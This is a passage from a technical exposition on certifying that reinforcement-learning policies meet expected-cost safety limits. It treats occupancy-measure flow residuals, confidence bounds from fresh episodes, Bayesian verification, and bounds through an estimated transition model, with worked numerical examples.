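The reported vector understated the cost by 0.0426, while the bound allowed for 0.464, about eleven times as much. To see where the slack comes from, let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted total cost, unscaled, when it starts in s. The cost error is then exactly

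$$\langle c,\mu\rangle - \langle c,\nu\rangle = \sum_s r(s)\,V(s),$$

which follows from another lemma that Kamoutsi and colleagues prove. For the always-fast policy, V is 0.826 from N and 1.743 from H. Moving a residual of 0.0464 from N to H therefore changes the cost by 0.0464 × 0.917 = 0.0426. The general bound has to allow for a difference of 10 between the two states, as if one of them led to a cost of 1 forever and the other to no cost at all. In this problem H releases the system after one step, so it hardly matters for long which state the system was in.

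A tester can use a tighter bound if the effect of the starting state fades at a known rate. *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek, 2014) assumes that one step under the policy multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most a fixed factor κ < 1. If ν sums to 1, the terms in the proof's series shrink by a factor of γκ at each step, and the cost allowance becomes R(ν)/(2(1−γκ)). For always fast, κ is 0.1, the difference between the chances of entering H from N and from H. The allowance falls from 0.464 to 0.051 and the cost bound from 0.504 to 0.091, against a true cost of 0.0826.

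In other problems the bound cannot be tightened. The shortcut policy from the previous section, with a true cost of 0.0472, wrecks the system with probability 0.0524 and otherwise leaves it in a depot. A vector that puts 0.1 on the starting state, 0.9 on the depot and nothing on the wreck gives a cost of zero. The flow equations for the wreck and the depot are each off by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.0524 = 0.0047, so the residual is only 0.0094. The cost bound is 0.0094/0.2 = 0.0472, exactly the true cost. The wreck and the depot never lead to a common state, so the error persists at every later step, but the residual includes only the step where it entered. This is a problem for safety work because rare, irreversible failures leave the smallest residual relative to the cost they hide. A tester who reduced the bound's allowance for error after seeing it overstate the error in ordinary problems would underestimate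 the cost in these cases.

Truncation is another case where the occupancy bound is exact. Suppose that someone computes a policy's occupancy correctly but stops after T steps, so that the vector contains steps 0 to T−1. In the flow equations, the inflow from each counted step matches the occupancy of the next, except at the end. The inflow from step T−1 has nowhere to go, and it leaves

$$r(s) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^T\Pr(s_T = s).$$

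The residual is therefore (1−γ)γ^T, and dividing it by 1−γ gives γ^T, the total weight of the omitted steps. No entry of the vector is too large, so the true cost lies between the truncated cost and that cost plus γ^T. The factor of one half does not apply because the vector sums to less than 1. The missing weight falls below 0.001 after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 688 steps at γ = 0.99.

### The effect of the horizon

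A fixed residual means very different things at different discount factors. The columns on error assume a vector that sums to 1.

| Discount γ | Occupancy error allowed by a residual of 0.001 | Cost error allowed by the same residual | Residual needed to keep the cost error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

At γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.001 allows an occupancy error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.05, which equals the entire cost limit in the running example.

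The number of states also matters, because the residual is a sum. If a solver accepts an error of up to 0.000001 in each flow equation, then with 10,000 states the errors could add up to 0.01. At γ = 0.99, this allows a cost error of 0.5. The solver's status message would still report that every constraint was satisfied, so the tester should compute the sum directly from the final vector.

### A valid vector for the wrong policy

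The flow residual compares a vector with the policy extracted from it, but the operator may be running a different policy. In the running example, the linear program's solution chooses "fast" about 54% of the time, has a valid occupancy measure, and just meets the limit. But if the deployment software always takes the most probable action in each state, it runs a different policy from the one the vector describes, and the system goes fast every time with a cost of 0.0826.

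A similar mistake is possible when combining policies. Li and colleagues average the occupancy measures from all episodes and return the policy extracted from the average. Averaging the action probabilities generally gives a different policy. For always slow and always fast, averaging the measures gives a policy that chooses "fast" 48% of the time, while averaging the probabilities gives one that chooses it 50% of the time. The difference is small here, but a certificate for one of these policies does not cover the other.

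To tie the vector to the deployed policy π, the tester checks one equation for each state-action pair:

$$\nu(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')P(s\mid s',a')\Big].$$

The bracket is the total that should be in state s, and the vector must divide it among the actions in the deployed policy's proportions. Summing the absolute errors over all state-action pairs gives a fixed-policy residual. The earlier proof applies to this residual with pairs in place of states, so the vector differs from the deployed policy's true occupancy by at most the residual divided by 1−γ. This bound also holds for vectors with negative entries, because the tester no longer has to extract a policy from the vector.

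Compared with the "always fast" policy, the linear program's solution has a "slow" entry that is 0.438 too large and a "fast" entry that is 0.438 too small. The fixed-policy residual is 0.877, far too large to pass. In general, this residual is at most the flow residual plus the total difference between the vector's split among actions and the deployed policy's. Reporting these two parts separately shows whether the vector violates the dynamics or belongs to another policy.

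*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) assigns equal probability to every action in states with zero occupancy, which is a common default. A deployed network will usually act differently in those states. This makes no difference if the vector is exactly valid, but it may if the vector is slightly invalid, because the deployed policy can then enter a state where the vector is zero, and its cost depends on what it does next. The bound allows for any behaviour in those states, but the certificate should still specify the policy as deployed, including how it acts there.

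### Normalising and clipping

People often divide a vector by its sum or set its negative entries to zero before passing it on. Either step can make an invalid vector look closer to valid than it is.

Suppose someone computes the always-fast policy's occupancy but stops after two steps, getting 0.181 in N and 0.009 in H. These entries sum to only 0.19, so the truncation is obvious, and the missing weight of 0.81 rules out any useful conclusion. Dividing by 0.19 gives 0.9526 and 0.0474. The vector now sums to 1 and its cost is below the limit of 0.05, although the policy's true cost is 0.0826. Episodes start in N, so the first two steps are safer than average, and normalising gives the missing later steps the same proportions. Checking that the entries sum to 1 would miss this error, but the flow check still catches it because the normalised vector's residual of 0.077 gives a cost bound of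 0.43.

Negative entries can be harder to spot because a vector that contains them can still satisfy the flow equations exactly. In the two-state problem, the vector with 1.0990 on "slow", −0.0999 on "fast" and 0.0009 on H has a residual of zero and sums to 1. Its reported cost of 0.0009 is about a tenth of the safest policy's cost, because the negative entry on "fast" cancels most of the real flow into H. Setting that entry to zero leaves the always-slow policy, which has a true cost of 0.0089. If the limit were 0.005, the original vector would appear to meet it, although no policy can.

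Let m be the total size of the negative entries. Removing them can add up to (1+γ)m to the residual and moves the vector by m. The original vector therefore differs from the true occupancy of the policy extracted from its positive entries by at most (R(ν)+2m)/(1−γ). In practice it is simpler to clip the vector, normalise it, and then compute both the cost and the residual from the result. It is a mistake to take the residual from one version of the vector and the cost from another. In the example above, the final vector has a residual of 0.016 and a cost bound of 0.083. It no longer appears to meet the limit of 0.005, but the bound is also too loose to certify always slow at 0.05.

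### Problems too large to check state by state

When researchers applied linear programs to problems with too many states to list, they had to accept infeasible vectors and account for how far those vectors violated the constraints. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues brought this approach to the occupancy side of the linear program in 2014. (They report that Desai and colleagues had allowed slack in the corresponding constraints on value functions in 2012.) They searched a family of vectors described by a few features. Because such a family may contain no valid vector, they added a penalty for negative entries and flow violations to the cost, and minimised the sum by stochastic gradient descent.

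Their setting was long-run average cost, with no discounting. If the negative entries total at most ε′ and the flow violations at most ε″, they prove that a vector summing to 1 is within

$$\tau\,\ln(1/\varepsilon')\,(2\varepsilon'+\varepsilon'') + 3\varepsilon'$$

of the true long-run distribution of its policy. Here τ measures how slowly the system forgets its starting state. Without a discount factor, forgetting is all that stops an error from lasting indefinitely, which is why they need the mixing assumption. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, extended the method to discounted cost, where they could drop that assumption. Their bound has a factor of 1/(1−γ) instead.

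The penalty method can also produce a vector like the false pass. For always fast, each reduction of 0.01 in the reported cost below its true value raises the residual by 0.0218. If the penalty weight on the residual is below about 0.46, reducing the vector's time in H lowers the penalised total, so the minimum is a vector with no time in H. With a weight of 1/(2(1−γ)), which is 5 here, the penalised total for a nonnegative vector that sums to 1 equals the cost bound derived earlier, so it is never lower than the true cost of the vector's policy.

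Even a single pass through the flow equations may take too long if there are billions of them. The 2019 paper estimates the violations by sampling. For the flow residual, this means drawing states at random from a chosen distribution q, computing |r(s)| exactly for each one and averaging |r(s)|/q(s), which gives an unbiased estimate of the residual. Computing r(s) takes little work when few state-action pairs lead to s. Tetris, for example, has a vast number of board positions, but each has only a few neighbours.

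The sample size depends on the largest possible value of |r(s)|/q(s), not directly on the number of states. If that value is 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 sampled states are enough to estimate the residual to within 0.001 with probability 95%. The tester has to know the largest value in advance, since a sample can easily miss one rare state with a large error. The 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.001 also counts towards the certificate's failure probability δ.

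Combining the flow equations before checking them takes less computation. The tester chooses a few features, each of which assigns a number to every state, and checks whether the residual weighted by each feature sums to zero. An invalid vector can pass this check. For example, if the only feature equals 1 in every state, the weighted residual is zero whenever the vector sums to 1. The false pass of 0.96 and 0.04 therefore satisfies the combined constraint exactly, even though its full residual is 0.0928. Adding a feature that equals 1 only in N would expose it. With 1,000 states and ten features, however, the residual can still be nonzero in at least 990 independent directions while every combined constraint holds.

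Kamoutsi and colleagues use combined constraints of this kind, which are sufficient under a condition they call the coherence assumption. It requires that, for any candidate in the family and any function on the states with values between −2 and 2, some permitted combination of the features gives the candidate's residual the same weighted total as the function does. A nonzero residual always has a nonzero total under some such function, so some permitted combination of the features also gives it a nonzero total. Under this assumption, they bound the full violation by the algorithm's optimisation error plus a term for how poorly the features represent the optimal value function.

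The assumption is reasonable in a proof about a learning algorithm, but it is much harder to rely on in a certificate, because it concerns the residuals of every candidate in the family, which the features were meant to spare the tester from computing. Kamoutsi and colleagues note that a feature matrix with orthonormal rows satisfies the assumption. But that matrix has one row per state, so its rows can be orthonormal only if there are at least as many features as states, and then combining the constraints does not reduce their number. The sampled residual is usually safer for a certificate, because it depends on a single bound that the tester can state and defend.

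## Certifying cost from fresh episodes of the policy

The flow check requires the transition kernel, but a tester who can run the policy can estimate its expected cost without the kernel or an occupancy vector, by averaging the cost of new episodes. To turn that estimate into a certificate, the tester adds a confidence radius to allow for sampling error and follows a few rules for collecting the data.

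### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, so that nothing in the test changes how it acts.
2. Fix the number of episodes n, the failure probability δ and the formula for the radius.
3. Run n independent episodes that played no part in training or choosing the policy.
4. Compute each episode's normalised cost and average the results.
5. Add the radius, and certify the policy only if the sum is at most the limit b.

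The probability that the average falls below the true cost by more than the radius is at most δ. The procedure can certify a policy whose cost exceeds b only if this happens, so it certifies such a policy with probability at most δ.

This argument doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the policy as given, and its guarantee for policies that face many tasks assumes nothing about their training.

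Freezing the policy matters because all the episodes must come from the same policy. The training algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) keeps a running count of safe and unsafe episodes. But each episode comes from a slightly altered copy of a policy that is itself changing, so the count doesn't measure the safety of any single policy. Belzner and Wirsing therefore verify the frozen policy on episodes outside the training loop.

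An average cost below the limit is not enough to certify a policy, because a policy whose expected cost is just over the limit would pass that test about half the time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots average costs over separate evaluation trajectories, which is a reasonable way to monitor training, and notes that computing the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many trajectories.

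### Why the episode is the unit of evidence

An episode of 100 steps does not provide 100 independent observations, because each state depends on the one before. Treating the steps as independent can make an unsafe policy look safe. For example, suppose the shortcut policy's chance of wrecking the system in an episode is 0.1 instead of 0.0524, so its expected cost is 0.09, above the limit of 0.05. The chance of seeing no wreck in ten episodes is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

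If that happens, the tester has 1,000 recorded steps and no costs. If the tester treats the steps as independent, Hoeffding's inequality (explained below) gives a radius of 0.039, and the policy passes. This test therefore has a failure probability of at least 35%, although the tester intended 5%. If the tester counts the ten episodes instead, the radius is 0.39, and the policy does not pass.

The episodes also have to be independent. To ensure this, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) samples each starting state independently, draws new noise for every episode and resets the simulator completely. It tests policies that a vendor supplies as a black box, so it can observe only what the policy does. These conditions are easy to break by accident. A simulator that restarts from the same random seed may produce a thousand copies of one episode, and if a robot heats up over a day of testing,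 each run affects the next.

### Two ways to handle an infinite horizon

The discounted cost is a sum over infinitely many steps, but every test has to end. The tester can stop recording after T steps and add γ^T, the largest possible discounted cost of the missing steps, to the upper bound. The policy can pass only if this allowance is smaller than its margin. The even mix has a margin of 0.0028, so it cannot pass with recordings shorter than 56 steps, however many episodes the tester runs. The 100 steps in the certificate template are well above this minimum.

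The other option is to stop at a random time, which requires no allowance. Before each run the tester draws a stopping time τ with

$$\Pr(\tau = t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t,$$

runs the policy until step τ, and records only the cost of the state and action at that step. As in the sampling interpretation of the occupancy measure, the final state-action pair is one draw from μ, so its expected cost is exactly ⟨c, μ⟩. At γ = 0.9, a run takes nine moves on average. In the two-state problem, the recorded cost is 1 if the run ends in H and 0 otherwise.

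The tester must draw τ without looking at the episode, because an operator who ends a run early when the system is about to enter H would lower the recorded cost. If equipment or time limits the length of a run, the tester can record a cost of 1 for every run that reaches the limit. This keeps the upper bound valid and raises the expected result by at most the probability of reaching the limit.

Each run contributes only the cost of its last step, τ, because the three bounds below apply only to samples with a fixed upper limit. Adding up the costs of all steps through τ and multiplying by 1−γ also gives the right expected value, because the run reaches step t with probability γ^t. But this sum has no upper limit, since a run can be arbitrarily long.

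### Three confidence bounds

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the recorded costs, each between 0 and 1, and let X̄ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

$$\langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle \le \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The radius does not depend on the data, so the tester can compute it when planning the test. It is also pessimistic for safety work, because it allows for costs that vary as much as possible, while a safe policy's costs are mostly zero.

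Bennett's inequality replaces the radius with √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n), where V is the variance of a single recorded cost. The tester does not know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a version that uses the sample variance Vₙ:

$$\langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle \le \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

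The proof allocates half of δ to Bennett's inequality and the other half to the chance that the sample variance is too low, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. The last term accounts for not knowing the variance and for possible rare, large costs. If costs lie between 0 and R instead of 0 and 1, this term and Hoeffding's entire radius are both R times as large.

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies when each recorded cost is either 0 or 1. If k of the n draws have cost 1, the upper bound U is the probability at which k or fewer such draws would occur with probability exactly δ:

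$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

U equals the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. GS and colleagues choose this bound because the usual normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. After ten clean runs, for example, the sample variance is zero, so the normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.26.

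All three bounds require independent observations. Maurer and Pontil's bound also holds when the observations have different distributions, which helps when the tester deliberately varies the starting conditions. The bound then covers the average over the tested conditions.

The next table gives the approximate number of geometric draws at which each bound equals the limit of 0.05 for a typical sample. The failure probability is also 0.05.

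| Bound | Always slow (margin 0.0411) | Even mix (margin 0.0028) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 890 | 186,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 320 | 47,000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 59 | 16,000 |

The Hoeffding figures come from setting the radius equal to the margin m, which gives n = ln(20)/(2m²). The even mix has a margin about one-fourteenth of the always-slow policy's, so it needs about 210 times as many draws.

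For the even mix, the variance of a draw is 0.0472 × 0.9528 = 0.0449, compared with the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. The leading variance term in Bennett's inequality alone equals the margin at about 33,500 draws. The empirical Bernstein bound requires 47,000 because it also splits δ and includes the last term.

For costs of 0 or 1, Clopper–Pearson is the best of the three because it uses the exact distribution of the count. If the costs are graded, a tester using geometric draws can convert them to 0 or 1, for example by recording a final cost of 0.3 as 1 with probability 0.3 and as 0 otherwise. This keeps the expected value but adds variance. Empirical Bernstein is usually better for graded costs that vary little relative to their possible range, but at δ = 0.05 it needs more than about 50 observations to beat Hoeffding's inequality, even if the sample variance is zero.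 Hoeffding's inequality is useful for planning, for small samples and for costs spread over the whole range. The tester has to choose one bound in advance, because reporting the lowest of several gives several chances for error.

Whole discounted totals are another source of graded costs, and they vary much less than geometric draws. For the even mix, their variance is 0.0019. No total can exceed 0.474, the earlier maximum of 4.74 converted to the normalised scale. With that range, the empirical Bernstein bound reaches the limit at about 4,200 episodes, about a quarter of the 16,000 geometric draws that Clopper–Pearson needs. But at 100 steps per episode, those episodes take 420,000 steps, while the geometric draws take about 144,000. Geometric draws are therefore faster in a simulator that resets instantly. If a person has to carry the robot back to its starting position, whole episodes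 are probably better.

### How often a safe policy passes

The sample sizes in the table are too small for a reliable test. When the radius equals the margin, a safe policy passes only if its average cost in the sample is no higher than its true cost. This happens about half the time, so the test's power is about 50%. An operator who tests the always-slow policy with 890 draws and Hoeffding's inequality should expect a little over half of the tests to end as "unresolved", even though the policy's true cost is less than a fifth of the limit.

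For 95% power, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1,130 draws for always slow and 308,000 for the even mix. Clopper–Pearson needs 153 and about 62,000. Always slow can pass after 59 draws if none ends in H, but the chance of that is only 59%.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, describe the same trade-off. They simulate possible futures of a game-playing agent to estimate the probability that it will stay safe for the next few steps. If the required probability is 1−ε and the sampling error is at most ϵ, their strict rule accepts only estimates of at least 1−ε+ϵ. This rule rarely accepts an unsafe case, but when the true probability is less than ϵ above the requirement, it may refuse a safe case with probability up to 1−δ. Subtracting ϵ from the requirement instead would rarely refuse a safe case but might accept an unsafe one.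 They choose the strict rule, which is also the one a certificate needs.

Even a large sample may not be enough to certify a policy whose failure rate is close to the threshold, as one of GS and colleagues' tests shows. They count an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, and they accept a failure probability of at most 5%. In a driving task, one agent failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, but the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.1%, so they report the result as "Fail". With three verdicts, it would be "unresolved", since the observed rate is below the threshold and more episodes might settle whether the agent passes.

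### One cost or the whole occupancy vector

The tester can also estimate the whole occupancy measure from the same geometric draws, by counting how often runs end in each state-action pair and dividing by n. Multiplying this vector by the costs gives exactly the same average cost as estimating it directly, and the vector could answer other questions as well. But a guarantee that covers every entry of the vector at once takes far more data than a guarantee for one cost.

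With K state-action pairs, the total absolute error of the estimated vector satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\sum_{s,a}|\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term bounds the expected error. Each entry has a typical error of at most √(μ(s,a)/n), and the sum over K entries is largest when the policy spreads its time evenly across them. The second term allows for an unlucky sample. Changing one draw moves the total error by at most 2/n, which limits how far the total error can be from its expected value.

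As with the flow residual, the cost error is at most half the total error. Suppose a problem has K = 10,000 state-action pairs and the tester makes 186,000 draws. The vector bound then allows a cost error of 0.119, while Hoeffding's radius for a single cost is 0.0028. The vector bound would need about 327 million draws to reach 0.0028. A tighter vector bound would not help much, because the actual total error grows with the square root of K when a policy spreads its time evenly.

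The error in estimating a single cost does not grow this way, because errors in different entries mostly cancel. The estimate is an average of n numbers between 0 and 1, so its error does not depend on K. The errors cancel only if the tester fixes the cost function before seeing the data. If the tester first looked at the estimated vector and then assigned a cost of 1 to exactly the states that the sample underrepresented, the errors would no longer cancel.

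A bound on the whole vector covers even this case, because it holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1. Testers rarely need a bound that general. If they can list the cost functions in advance, they can use Maurer and Pontil's version of Hoeffding's inequality for a finite list, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) for M cost functions. At δ = 0.05, covering 1,000 cost functions takes only 3.3 times as many draws as covering one.

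Some testers care more about the spread of episode totals than about the time spent in each state. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) bounds the entire distribution of the total, then derives bounds on its mean, its quantiles and the average of its worst cases. These bounds all hold at the same time because they come from one band around the distribution. When the episodes come from the policy under test, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides the band. With 2,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it gives the probability of exceeding any budget to within 0.03, regardless of the number of states and even if the tester picks the budget after seeing the episodes.

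### Several limits

Many systems have limits on more than one cost, such as hazard, energy and wear. The tester can compute all three from the same episodes. If the bound on cost j fails with probability at most δⱼ, then the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the δⱼ, even when the costs depend on one another. For joint coverage of 95%, the tester therefore divides 0.05 among the limits. With an equal split among three limits, Hoeffding's inequality requires 37% more draws than it would for a single limit.

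The split need not be equal. If energy and wear are far below their limits and hazard is close to its own, the tester could assign 0.001 each to energy and wear and 0.048 to hazard. Hazard then needs less than 2% more draws than it would with the full 0.05, and energy and wear have enough margin to tolerate looser bounds. The tester has to fix the split before collecting data, like everything else in the template.

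The tester does not need to split δ if the only output is a single verdict on all the limits together. Suppose the procedure certifies the policy only if each cost passes its own test at 0.05. An unsafe policy breaks at least one limit, and it can be certified only if the test for that limit makes an error, which happens with probability at most 0.05. The tester must split δ when the certificate lists which limits the policy meets, because each item on the list could be wrong.

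GS and colleagues are in this second situation. They test each policy under a grid of noise levels and report the region in which it is reliable. For a grid of nine settings and a total failure probability of 0.1, each test has a failure probability of about 0.011, so the whole region has 90% confidence.

### A test on 75 trained policies

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies these bounds to policies that imitate recorded behaviour. Its main method selects safe trajectories from a dataset, certifies that at most a given fraction of them are unsafe, and trains a policy to copy them. The certificate covers the selected data, not the policy. In one task, the unsafe fraction of the selected data was well below the limit, but the policy's average cost was almost three times its budget.

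Appendix K of their paper therefore tests the policies themselves on fifteen simulated tasks. In five, a robot must obey a speed limit, and in the other ten it must navigate around hazards. Haroon and Fleming trained five policies for each task from different random seeds, 75 in all. The limit on expected total cost per episode, undiscounted, is 20 for the speed tasks and 25 for the navigation tasks, and δ is 0.1.

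They first count how many of 100 episodes per policy exceed the budget. With all tasks pooled, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget is 0.224, compared with 0.627 for policies that copy the whole dataset and 0.243 for policies that copy only trajectories known to be safe. Pooling gives tighter bounds, but they describe a policy drawn at random from the pool, and a particular policy may be much worse.

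The count does not settle whether the expected cost is within budget, because it ignores how far an episode overspends. For that, they use Maurer and Pontil's bound on the totals. An episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, so with 100 episodes the last term alone is

$$\frac{7\times 1000\times\ln 20}{3\times 99}\approx 71,$$

about three times the budget. Even a policy with no cost in any of the 100 episodes could not pass. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran 2,000 new episodes of each policy, which reduces this term to 3.5.

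They kept the range at 1,000 instead of using the highest cost in the sample. Even if every sampled episode costs less than 50, the sample cannot rule out rare episodes with much higher costs. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in 2.1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is 21, above the limit of 20, but it has a 12% chance of incurring no cost in 100 episodes. Any procedure that certifies a policy after 100 episodes without cost would therefore wrongly certify this one at least 12% of the time, more than the allowed 10%. For the speed tasks, then, no better formula could make 100 episodes enough.

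GS and colleagues' results show that a wide reward range can make a bound uninformative even with 10,000 episodes. One agent had an average reward of 26.45, but Hoeffding's lower bound on its expected reward was −273.54. With δ divided among nine noise settings, this gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000. Proving a narrower range from the structure of the task would tighten the bound more than running a few thousand extra episodes.

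With 2,000 episodes per policy, Haroon and Fleming certify all five policies in ten of the fifteen tasks. The table shows five of the tasks. For each, it gives the mean over all five policies and the highest upper bound for any of them.

| Task | All five certified | Limit | Highest upper bound | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 20 | 5.8 | 1.50 |
| PointGoal2 | Yes | 25 | 24.0 | 18.47 |
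| CarButton2 | No | 25 | 26.1 | 18.40 |
| PointCircle1 | No | 25 | 65.8 | 20.96 |
| Swimmer | No | 20 | 221.3 | 59.69 |

CarButton2 and PointCircle1 both look safe from their mean costs, but they miss certification for different reasons. In CarButton2, each policy's average cost is within the limit and the highest bound exceeds it by only 1.1, so more episodes might well certify the remaining policies. In PointCircle1, three policies average between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two average 59.1 and 27.6. Those two appear to break the limit even though the mean over all five is within it, and more testing would probably confirm this. An operator deploys one policy, so the test has to be on that policy rather than on the training method's average.

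The two bad policies would have been hard to spot without running them. Haroon and Fleming looked for warning signs in the size and quality of the training selections, but each measure explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. The same twelve of fifteen tasks looked safe on average with 100 episodes and with 2,000, and the extra episodes only made certification possible.

Each of these bounds has its own 10% failure probability, and Haroon and Fleming do not claim that all 75 hold together. Dividing a single 10% failure probability among the 75 policies would raise the last term of the bound from 3.5 to 8.5, and PointGoal2 would no longer pass.

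### Bayesian verification

Belzner and Wirsing apply a Bayesian test to the probability that an episode is safe. The test starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of this probability is before any data arrive. Their prior is uniform, so it treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s safe and v unsafe episodes, the updated distribution is Beta with parameters s+1 and v+1. Their confidence that the policy meets the requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability.

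The procedure updates this confidence after every episode. It accepts the policy when the confidence reaches a chosen level, and rejects it when the confidence in a violation reaches the same level. In one experiment, an agent has to follow a moving particle without colliding with it too often. Accepting the policy requires 98% confidence that at least 85% of episodes are safe. Verification stops after 1,000 episodes if neither confidence has reached that level, so this procedure can also end without accepting or rejecting the policy.

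The result is the probability that this particular policy is safe, given the prior and the data, which the other bounds cannot provide. For a fixed number of episodes, the uniform prior has exactly the same effect on the pass rule as adding one clean episode to a Clopper–Pearson test. With geometric draws in the two-state problem, a policy passes at 95% confidence after 58 clean draws instead of 59.

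The prior has more influence early in the test. A uniform prior gives only a 5% chance that the cost is below 0.05, so the test starts with a 95% probability that the policy is unsafe. If one of the first six draws ends in H, the procedure immediately rejects the policy. This would happen in about 5% of tests of the always-slow policy and 25% of tests of the even mix, although both are safe. A Clopper–Pearson lower bound would not support "violated" on so little evidence.

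Checking after every draw also increases the risk of a false pass. With the same settings, a policy whose cost is just above 0.05 passes more than 9% of the time, because each new draw is another chance to reach the required confidence. The Bayesian guarantee still holds no matter when the tester stops. If policies were drawn from the prior, at most 5% of those that passed would be unsafe. But this guarantee averages over policies, and a certificate as defined here has to limit the error for each unsafe policy.

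An informative prior, such as one based on records of earlier versions of the same controller, can save many episodes. But a prior equivalent to 59 clean draws would certify a new version before its first episode, so anyone who relies on a Bayesian verdict needs to see the prior and the evidence behind it.

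## Certifying through an estimated transition model

Fresh episodes provide evidence about one policy, so an operator who changes the policy has to collect new ones. The tester can instead sample transitions from the environment, estimate the transition kernel, and compute the highest cost the policy could have under any kernel consistent with the data. The policy passes if this cost is within the limit. The tester can reuse the samples for other policies because the transition probabilities do not depend on how a policy chooses its actions.

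The simplest source of transitions is a generative model, a simulator that can start in any state, take any action and return a random next state. In the two-state problem, suppose the tester draws 2,000 next states for each action in N. "Slow" leads to H 20 times and "fast" 200 times, so the estimated hazard rates are 0.01 and 0.1. The tester knows the costs and that H always returns the system to N.

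### The flow check with an estimated kernel

Let P̂ be the estimated kernel and ν a candidate vector with no negative entries. The tester can compute the estimated residual, which uses P̂ in place of P:

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\,\hat P(s\mid s',a') - \sum_a \nu(s,a).$$

Subtracting this from the true residual removes everything except the inflow:

$$r(s)-\hat r(s) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\big[P(s\mid s',a')-\hat P(s\mid s',a')\big].$$

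Taking absolute values and summing over s gives

$$R(\nu) \le \hat R(\nu) + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,e(s,a), \qquad e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

The true residual is therefore at most the estimated residual plus γ times the occupancy-weighted average error of the transition rows, where a row lists the next-state probabilities for one state-action pair. The same inequality holds for the fixed-policy residual, which ties the vector to the deployed policy.

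The tester does not know e(s,a) but can bound it. A row is a probability distribution, so the earlier bound for an estimated occupancy vector applies to it. With n samples per row, at most k possible successors and M rows, all rows satisfy

$$e(s,a) \le E = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

at once, with probability at least 1−δ. If ν sums to 1 and the costs lie between 0 and 1, the earlier conversion from residual to cost gives

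$$\langle c,\mu\rangle \le \langle c,\nu\rangle + \frac{\hat R(\nu)+\gamma E}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

If the rows have different numbers of samples, E becomes an average weighted by ν. The bound accounts for several kinds of error:

- R̂(ν) is computational error. The tester can calculate it exactly and reduce it with more computing.
- E is sampling error, which shrinks only with more data. Pairs that the candidate never uses have no weight, so they need no samples.
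- The factor 1/(2(1−γ)) allows for both errors persisting through later steps.
- δ is the probability that the samples were so unrepresentative that some row's error exceeds its bound.

If the tester also has to estimate the starting distribution, they add 1−γ times the estimate's total absolute error to the residual. If the costs are unknown, the tester also needs upper bounds on them.

For the even mix, the estimated kernel gives a cost of 0.0472 and an estimated residual of zero. Each row in N has two outcomes, so its total error is twice the error in its hazard rate. With probability 95%, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the hazard-rate error by 0.033 in either direction for both rows simultaneously. The residual is then at most 0.9 × 0.9528 × 0.066 = 0.057, and the cost bound is 0.0472 + 0.284 = 0.331, far above the limit of 0.05. The version for systems that forget their starting state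 lowers the bound to 0.078, which is still above the limit.

### How a kernel error changes the cost

The bound is loose for the same reason as with a known kernel. If V(s) is again the policy's true expected discounted total, unscaled, from state s, and the estimated residual is zero, the cost error is exactly

$$\langle c,\mu\rangle-\langle c,\nu\rangle = \gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

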